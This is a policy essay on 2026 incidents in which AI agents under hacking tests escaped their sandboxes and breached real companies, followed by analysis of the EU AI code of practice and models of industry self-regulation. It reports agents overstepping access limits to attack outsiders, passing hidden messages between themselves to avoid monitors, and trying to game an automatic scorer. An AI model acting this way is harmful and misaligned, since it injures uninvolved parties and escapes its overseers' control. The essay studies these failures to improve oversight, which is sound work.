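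The penalties also look too small to explain much. A $1 million fine is small for Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1.3 trillion soon after its shares began trading on 19 November. Its new shareholders may matter more, because they can sue over misleading statements, and lawyers for a listed company tend to prefer cautious wording.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request came after the Hugging Face attack, when the company needed to repair its reputation. It also fits Anthropic's argument about collective action, since a stricter rule puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when its competitors have to follow it too.

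## What the 2026 AI agent breaches showed about testing practice

The attack on Hugging Face that led California to sue OpenAI was one of several similar breaches in 2026. In each, a developer was testing the hacking skills of an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. The agent reached the real internet and broke into computers whose owners had not agreed to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had at least one such case. Outsiders had been able to learn little from these companies' safety frameworks about how they ran the tests, and most of what the public now knows comes from the companies' explanations of what went wrong.

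### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The OpenAI agents that broke into it were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. It had switched off the safeguards in customers' versions to measure what the models could do without them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a research model OpenAI did not plan to release accounted for about 95% of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

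OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that dates the main events.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving each other messages, during training, in an internal service that supplied software packages | Nothing |
| Late May | Reached the internet through the same service | An internal team noticed, but the tests went on |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network, which set off an alert | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
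| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service, over which they had gained administrator control | Took the service offline and tightened access to it |
| 7–8 July | Found a new way to exchange messages and get online | Had just allowed hacking tests to resume |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up an alert, stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |

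The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week. I put more weight on what some of its staff knew earlier. By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents in the test were using the service as a message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand this on 5 July, so they approved a fix for the break-in that did not address the communication between agents. In Waldman's interviews,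 privacy rules that executives believed in had not reached the engineers, whereas at OpenAI the people closest to the tests had seen a problem that their leaders had not.

Several safeguards were missing or too weak. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most staff use of coding agents, but not these tests. The sandboxes relied on a shared service with previously unknown flaws. It was also unclear who should stop a test, or when.

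The test made matters worse by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task seldom gave up, and OpenAI had given some of them enormous amounts of computing power to keep trying.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often stated plainly in their written reasoning what they were doing. But OpenAI made its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the figure probably overstates how much warning they would have given in July.

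### Four developers and one contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations, three in all. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a security firm that several developers hire to test their models.

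The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's network to find hidden information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

In one case Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and led to the theft of a security company's credentials. In the third it scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing its account, and neither had noticed anything.

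The models reacted differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs, even after its written reasoning had identified the system as real. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic cautiously suggests that more advanced models may behave better, but three different situations are too few to test that.

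On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Hours earlier, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* had reported the breach, citing unnamed sources, one of whom said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems.

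Google waited longest to disclose its breaches. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, which told Google in late July. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google decided not to publish this, on the grounds that the model had done no damage, and confirmed it only on 18 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said it had told the three companies and the federal authorities, and that the model had stopped when it found that the systems were real.

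Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is poor, because the three companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws, as a company offering a bounty does, and Google's model was not looking for flaws on their behalf. In Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*, Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, objected that models were going out of bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

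| Developer | When the breach happened | When the developer learned of it | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Meta | During tests of Muse Spark 1.1 | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |

The Hugging Face attack happened in OpenAI's own test environment, so Irregular had no part in it. But OpenAI was also a client of Irregular, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the developers whose models attacked outsiders during the firm's tests.

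Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and on 27 July it told Irregular what it had found. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, so it seems to have checked its other clients' tests after hearing from Anthropic. Without OpenAI's announcement, Google might still not know what Gemini did in May.

Accounts of the fault at Irregular differ. Meta called it a misconfiguration, while Anthropic cited both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular said the models were not supposed to get online. But Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, also cites an unnamed source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and describes the tests as typically internet-enabled. If so, Irregular may have run some tests much as usual while its clients assumed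 it had cut the connection. A written specification signed by both sides would probably have exposed the difference before any model ran.

### What the safety frameworks had covered

The frameworks dealt mainly with stolen weights and misused products. METR looked for nine elements in twelve frameworks, and none of the nine was about containing a model while its developer tests it, though some frameworks may have mentioned this briefly.

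| Developer | Related risks in its published documents | What the breach revealed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loss of control, in the framework of May 2026 that it wrote for regulators, but not in its Preparedness Framework | Its monitors did not cover the tests, and an alert in June did not stop them |
| Anthropic | Misalignment and sabotage by highly capable models | Nobody had properly checked the internet connection or watched the logs in real time |
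| Google | Models that pursue goals their developers did not intend | It learned of the breaches from a contractor, about two months later |
| Meta | Help with cyberattacks | A contractor had left the internet connection open |

A developer could have followed every threshold in its framework and still had one of these breaches. Anthropic attributes its cases mostly to operational failure, because its models were doing the assigned exercise and had wrong information about where they were. A framework designed to detect dangerous goals would miss such a failure.

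Disclosure has a similar gap. System cards accompany major releases, but the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, and one of Anthropic's three models was an internal research model. Outsiders would normally have learned nothing about how the two companies tested these models.

The frameworks may have contributed to the breaches. Seven of the twelve commit developers to tests that bring out a model's full abilities, which in practice means switching safeguards off. This is sensible, because testing with safeguards on may underestimate what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. But containment then depends entirely on the sandbox, and the frameworks gave much less guidance on how strong the sandbox should be or who should monitor it.

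### Was lax supervision a sectoral norm?

Testing without safeguards was clearly a norm, and it was partly written down. OpenAI and Anthropic both defend the practice, and Anthropic adds that it is safe only when the test environment is properly contained.

It is harder to establish that developers normally left such tests unsupervised. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* warned that two disclosures in nine days did not amount to an industry pattern. That was reasonable before Meta and Google confirmed their cases. But those cases don't settle the matter, because an Irregular spokesperson confirmed to Sabin that the same security issues were behind Google's case and the other developers'. As evidence of how often test environments have faulty internet settings, the four cases are closer to one observation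 than to four.

The breaches are better evidence on whether developers checked their contractor's work. Each client could have tested the connection or read its own logs, but there is no sign that any of them caught the problem before late July. OpenAI's own environment had the same weakness without Irregular's involvement. These cases suggest that at least some of the largest developers relied on isolation without checking whether it had failed. Nobody has published comparable evidence about smaller developers, or about those that do all their testing themselves.

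A contractor that many companies share can spread a practice through an industry without anyone agreeing to it. Irregular's clients compete with each other and follow different frameworks, yet they ended up with the same fault. Fixes can spread the same way. Irregular says it has fixed all the known issues on its side, which would improve several developers' tests at once. Merchants also share payment card assessors, but those assessors all check against one standard, whereas each developer seems to have agreed on procedures with Irregular separately, and not very clearly.

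If an injured company sued, a developer might argue that nobody in the industry supervised tests more closely. Learned Hand's opinion in the tugboat case would be a good answer, because it held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. OpenAI was already running monitors on other work, which shows that the precaution was available, just as one shipping line's use of radios did in that case. A better defence would be that monitoring costs too much, but the extra computing that OpenAI's new monitoring needs seems modest beside the damage that hundreds of agents can do.

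### What changed afterwards

OpenAI took the most drastic action because it had the most to fix. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI also required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, by contrast, responders understood much of what was happening and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule is easy to audit because the log records when the alert went out and when the run stopped.

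When OpenAI published the plan, it was also still developing the triggers for escalating misaligned behaviour and the tools to halt tests across the whole company. In mid-September it introduced a framework for reporting incidents and disclosed six further cases of misalignment, according to Yeni Şafak.

Anthropic said it would monitor test transcripts continuously and examine its contractors more rigorously. It also concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a monitoring site, adds that the company temporarily halted some training. Google told Sabin it had worked with its testing partner on changes but did not specify them. According to The National CIO Review's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During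 Security Test*, Meta promised a full retrospective once its investigation ended.

These are the companies' own descriptions. The strongest evidence that practice changed is the pauses, which cost money and delayed products. A promise to monitor better is weaker evidence because it costs a company nothing until someone checks it.

Politicians responded quickly. An early August letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) about Meta's case describes the breaches at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as the first publicly confirmed attacks that frontier models had launched on their own against real people and companies. California's investigation of OpenAI led to the November lawsuit. The White House accord's point about staff with enough authority to prevent hacking almost describes what OpenAI lacked on 27 June. An external auditor hired under the accord could begin by asking the developer for a list of its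 testing contractors and the date it last checked that their sandboxes were closed.

### How far to trust incident reports

The four developers held the logs, decided what to publish, and provided most of the explanations of the incidents. Forlini noted that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, and that its report was less technical than the one Hugging Face, the victim, had published four weeks earlier.

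Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, could check part of OpenAI's account. They spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and read about 1,300 agent transcripts with the help of AI. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Many people had thought the agents were after the test answers, but they already had a way to produce those. The investigators also found that the agents had been instructed to use only the intended method, a detail OpenAI had omitted.

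The terms of access limited what the investigators could learn about OpenAI. The company set the dates, and the investigation covered little before 7 July, so it left out the warnings in May and most of the events of June. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used.

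The three investigators could not read all the text in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warned that the model had made mistakes and that they could not rule out deception, though they found no specific case of it lying.

They are therefore a good source on what the agents did but a limited one on how OpenAI supervised them. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to give investigators the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not volunteer it. METR also has more questions than this investigation could answer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*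 reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first report can establish the basic facts sooner.

Anthropic had also opened talks with METR about a review with access to all the relevant transcripts. The review would be a useful check on Anthropic's description of its cases as mostly an operational failure, because an outsider with the transcripts could judge whether Opus 4.7's persistence fits it.

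Of the four, Anthropic described the most extensive search of its records, which found six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Google also had three incidents, but it didn't publish its total number of runs, so nobody can say whether its tests were safer or more dangerous than Anthropic's. Counting incidents would rank the two companies equally, although Anthropic had searched its records and Google had heard from its contractor.

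Even Anthropic's rate is easy to misread, because it counts only runs in which a model broke into something. It leaves out runs in which the internet was open by mistake but the model happened not to use it, which a safety inspector would also care about. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages and reaching the internet since May, and the public learned of it only because some of them later attacked a company that noticed. If other developers had similar lapses but their models never attacked anyone, there would be no victim to report them.

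## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The four developers decided for themselves when to tell the public about their 2026 breaches. Three of them, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, may have had to tell a regulator sooner because they had signed an EU code of practice. The code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

The code covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, whose duties the code explains.

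### Why the EU used a code

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market (a "provider") must document the model and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which currently means models whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (CSET, 2025), must also test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify how much testing or security is enough.

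In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The final Act comes close to that contradictory phrase, since the duties are law but the detailed instructions for meeting them are in a voluntary code. Technical standards would normally supply the detail, but they take years to write. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, states that late standards for high-risk AI systems had made compliance harder than expected.

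The Act allowed nine months for drafting the code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, received 427 submissions to a first consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. The office chose 13 independent experts to write the text without pay. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, who, with Huw Roberts, had interviewed experts about AI standards. The 13 experts produced three drafts, and the final version came out more than two months late.

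Dutch trade associations drafted their own codes, but AI developers could only comment on the EU code, which experts wrote and could finish without the developers' agreement. The experts did hold separate workshops for the developers, which gave them better access than other participants, who mostly attended large meetings where few could speak. The developers could also refuse to sign. Most of the companies that signed did so within about three weeks, so the final text probably already addressed their strongest objections.

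Outsiders will struggle to find out what those objections were because the experts promised not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. By contrast, the people who negotiated the Dutch codes described their bargaining to Hirsch.

Twenty-six companies accepted the original invitation to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and mentions xAI separately. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), Meta feared that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe.

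### What signing gives a company

Under the Act, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Unlike the code, a harmonised standard, which is an official European standard, gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity.

Signatories to the code do not get a presumption of conformity, as the legal commentary in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes. The objectives of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Commentators often miss this. CSET calls the presumption a strong incentive to sign, and both *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and Henry Papadatos's *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), in AI Frontiers, assume that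 signatories get one.

The AI Office could find that a signatory had followed every measure in the code and still broken the Act, so the code is not a safe harbour. Codes under the GDPR likewise count only as evidence of compliance.

Signing still helps companies. The Commission says it will generally trust signatories more and focus on whether they follow the code. It may also consider their commitments when setting fines. A company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and can expect more requests for information. CSET points out that the code indicates how much rigour officials will expect from non-signatories, so it probably influences Meta too.

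The Commission could give the code "general validity" through a formal act. The AI Act does not define the term, but general validity might make the code the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that refused to sign.

### From framework to model report

The safety and security chapter has ten commitments. A signatory first writes a safety framework, much like those that several developers already had, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework sets out the company's risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each one, and its estimate of when one of its models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and records any departures from it.

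Before releasing a model, the company identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other risks, such as those to public health or democratic processes, and writes scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

Next, the company tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. AI Frontiers calls this a major advance, because developers usually just compare test results with capability thresholds. But the estimate can be very loose, since a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

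The code also requires independent outsiders to test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the code's risk assessment process or the company cannot find anyone qualified. These testers may not depend on the company financially, which is a stricter condition than the payment card industry sets for its assessors.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has added safeguards and assessed the risks again. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's own frameworks, the measure has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But each company sets its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. Papadatos contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents at less than one per billion flight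 hours.

The code requires signatories to define their criteria for acceptable risk in advance. CSET argues that this prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release, but that is only partly right, because a signatory can update its framework if it records how and why. Anthropic has often revised its own.

Under the code's security measures, a signatory must protect its model weights against insiders and against outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million and several months to spend. It must also sandbox its models, or achieve the same protection in another way, to prevent a model from stealing its own weights. The listed measure does not mention attacks on other companies, such as those in 2026. None of the security requirements apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

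Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the day of release. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe the tests and their results, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples let regulators read what the model did, as well as the company's summary of it.

The public sees much less. Papadatos writes that companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, a condition CSET rightly criticises. The summaries may also leave out sensitive commercial information.

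### Reporting a breach

The ninth commitment is to report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
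| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

If Gemini's break-ins counted as a serious breach under the code, Google had five days from its contractor's warning in late July 2026 to send the AI Office a first report. The report would have had to cover the dates, the victims, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its role, Google's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. Google would then have had to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident was resolved. A final report, due within 60 days of resolution, would have explained the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs.

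Google could have argued that the breach was not serious, since it maintained that the model had done no damage. The code does not define "serious" for cyberattacks.

The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, which must keep them confidential. The code does not require the company to inform victims, as American breach notification laws do, or to make a public statement. Google could have met every deadline in the code without telling the public anything until September.

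This duty would not have applied to two kinds of case. Papadatos notes that the code does not cover models that a company uses only internally, which probably excludes the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The duty also does not extend to every near miss, such as a test in which the internet connection was open by mistake but the model did not use it. Under the code, a company should consider near misses when it reviews its framework, but it does not have to report each one. The AI Office would learn of them if the company connected them to a serious incident, or if they weakened its case for the model's safety so much that it had to update its Model Report.

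### How new the measures were

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for precedents for the safety and security measures in the code's third draft. It compares the measures with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards (documents that describe individual models). For most of the measures, it found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies.

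This can be true even if the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", as CSET says. A passage can be relevant to a measure without meeting it, and five companies out of more than a dozen may still be a minority.

Stelling and colleagues state that their report does not indicate legal compliance and takes no position on what the code or the companies should do. They compared documents, so they could show that a company had promised something similar to a measure in the code, but not that it had kept the promise. They used the March 2025 draft, which had 16 safety and security commitments, while the final text has ten. Their report is best read as evidence that the drafters did not invent most of the measures.

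### Who decides what the state of the art is

The code relies on terms whose meaning changes as the industry changes.

| Term | What it means in the code | Where the code uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at the time | As one way of meeting a duty to act appropriately |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | Model tests, risk modelling, risk estimates |
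| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer | Safeguards, monitoring after release |

The definition of best practice is circular. The Act requires companies to reduce risks, the code lets them do so through best practice where appropriate, and best practice is whatever the companies accept. If all of them neglect an expensive precaution, it is not best practice, and a company can defend skipping it by citing the others. In early 2026, for example, a developer could probably have defended leaving its hacking tests largely unsupervised, because at least some of its largest competitors did the same.

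The state of the art is meant to be a stricter standard than an industry's usual practice, like the one Learned Hand applied in the tugboat case. But somebody has to decide what counts as the state of the art, and if officials do so by looking at what the leading developers do, industry practice again sets the standard.

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to determine the state of the art. They argue that the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society groups, should determine it. They propose three criteria drawn from EU legal precedent. A measure should be technically feasible, its burden should be proportionate to its effect, and independent people should be able to check the claims made for it.

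*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), by The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the memo, describes the proposal in more detail. Anyone could submit evidence for a better method through a secure channel. The AI Office would assess it with help from a panel of scientists and add successful methods to a register. A university group could therefore raise the legal standard for OpenAI by publishing a better test, even if no company had adopted it. Ziosi helped write both the code and the memo, so the memo's reading of the term deserves some weight, although it does not bind the AI Office.

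The proposal would break the circle, but it depends on scarce evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence that AI risk management practices work in the real world. Much of that evidence comes from the developers, who have the models, test results and incident records. For now, the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs, helps to apply the code consistently. Outside experts would need a similarly regular role to have much influence.

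Defenders of the code can reply that even a standard based on company practice would bring the weakest companies up to the level of the best. The argument is good, partly because no company was best at everything. Papadatos noted in July 2025 that Anthropic's framework did not address manipulation and Meta's left out loss of control. The code requires signatories to assess both risks, so it combines the strengths of several frameworks.

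A leading developer gains if competitors must match its safety spending, but it may be slow to publish a better method that could become a legal requirement for itself. I think the argument works best for things that some developers already do well, such as testing for dangerous biological knowledge. It offers little help with things the whole industry has neglected.

### Enforcement and the companies that did not sign

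The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules for new models on 2 August 2026 and will gain it for existing models a year later, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). So when Google's contractor reported the Gemini breaches, companies already had to report serious incidents, but the AI Office could not yet fine them.

A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the penalty for a violation of California's SB 53. AI Frontiers still doubts that the fines will deter developers that already spend far more than they earn. The more serious doubt is whether the Commission will use its powers. The American government opposed the code, and 46 chief executives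 asked for a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose AI. *From Code to Compliance*, by the think tank interface, expects the outcome to depend on political will and institutional capacity.

These powers were only four months old at the start of December 2026. Outsiders will learn little from requests for information unless the Commission or the company publishes them. They would learn much more from a reasoned decision against a company, because the AI Office would have to explain what it had expected the company to do.

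The best evidence that the code has changed anything is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Its four risk categories are the ones every signatory must consider, so the list probably came from the code. The change is less visible in practice, since OpenAI kept publishing test results under its older framework. It could have given the AI Office the risk tiers missing from those results in a Model Report without the public seeing them.

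Comparisons with companies that did not sign are still crude. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compares eight developers' public documents with the code. It lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, which had all signed at least the safety and security chapter. Among the four that had not signed, it lists one for Meta but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. This does not show that signing made the difference, since Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks long before the code existed, and Meta published a new version of its framework four days after the code came out.

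The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly compares how developers draw out a model's full abilities in tests. It records, for instance, where a developer reported flexible limits on how much text a model could produce in cyber tests. Like Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledges, the comparison can give credit only for what developers published.

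The breaches of 2026 do not separate the groups either, since Meta had one as well as the three signatories.

Mistral AI may be a better test of the code's influence. It signed the code, even though METR found that it had not kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. If one of its models counts as having systemic risk, Mistral must give the AI Office an unredacted framework, although the public may never see more than a summary.

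## Proposals for a code binding frontier AI developers

The EU code leaves each developer to decide which risks are acceptable, and the public sees little of what the AI Office receives. People who want a stronger code have to decide who would check the companies and what the checker could do when a company falls short. Possible designs include two that American nuclear operators and stockbrokers already work under, two that California and Illinois have legislated for, and one that Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged.

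| Design | Where it comes from | Who checks | Position for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership body with peer inspection | US nuclear power | The body's staff and engineers from other members | An industry association exists but does not inspect |
| Self-regulatory body under a public agency | US securities | The body's examiners, with the agency above them | No such body or agency |
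| Private verifiers that the state designates | California's SB 813 | A private organisation that the developer chooses to hire | In law, but voluntary |
| Compulsory outside audit | Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor that the developer must hire | In law, with audits from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic's pledge of September 2026 | Outsiders who work inside the company | Pledged by two developers |

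### What the Frontier Model Forum does and lacks

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to a membership body for frontier developers. It publishes guidance on safety frameworks and testing, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

The Forum does not send inspectors to its members, publish how well each follows its guidance, or publish a scale of penalties. Its membership is also incomplete. xAI trains frontier models but was not among the six members when Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments.

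*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons for such a body from aviation and four from nuclear power. It makes five recommendations to industry consortia, including the Forum, and two to national regulators. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function because the companies have expertise and resources that governments lack.

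Simpson and colleagues chose two industries where consortia had been key to improving safety. These cases help explain how a successful consortium works, but they cannot show how often consortia succeed. The chemical industry, which also set up a voluntary programme after a disaster, is a useful check.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

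About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at a plant. The team watches operators, interviews staff and reads maintenance records, and INPO then rates the plant from one to five. The chief executive receives the report in private. Once a year INPO shows the ratings to the assembled chief executives, so that the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses he is endangering. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

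The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the main reason utilities accepted such intrusive inspection. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country, so each had a strong interest in how the others ran their reactors.

Rees also shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote bluntly to the utility's board, and the top executives left. INPO needed the regulator's action to make the company deal with the problem.

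American reactors ran at less than 60% of their capacity in 1980 and have averaged around 90% since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit. However, the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and every American utility belonged to INPO, so there was no outside group for comparison. INPO and the NRC also failed to catch corrosion in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid.

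The drawback of this design is its secrecy. INPO argues that staff speak frankly because the reports stay private. An anti-nuclear group asked the NRC for its copies of INPO reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. Members of a similar AI body would therefore learn a great deal about each other, while the public would learn very little. The body could give the public more information by publishing totals, such as how many sandboxes its inspectors tested and how many had an open internet connection.

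AI developers could report near misses, such as test runs in which internet access was left open by mistake, through a confidential system like the one pilots use. NASA runs that system for the US aviation regulator, and analysts publish the reports without identifying the people involved. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation usually keep their licence. With so few AI developers, however, an anonymous report might still be easy to trace.

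I doubt that one AI developer's failure would hurt the others as much as one utility's failure hurt the rest. Four developers had breaches in 2026, and customers kept using all of their products. A developer might even gain business from a competitor's accident. Developers would have a greater stake in each other's safety if governments made it clear that one company's disaster would stop everyone's training, but then much of the pressure would come from the threat of regulation, as it did at Peach Bottom.

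### Responsible Care

The American chemical manufacturers' association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies had to commit to the programme to stay in the association. Its codes covered matters such as preventing pollution, handling accidents and talking to people who lived near the plants. In the programme's early years, the association did not require outside audits or expel members that fell short.

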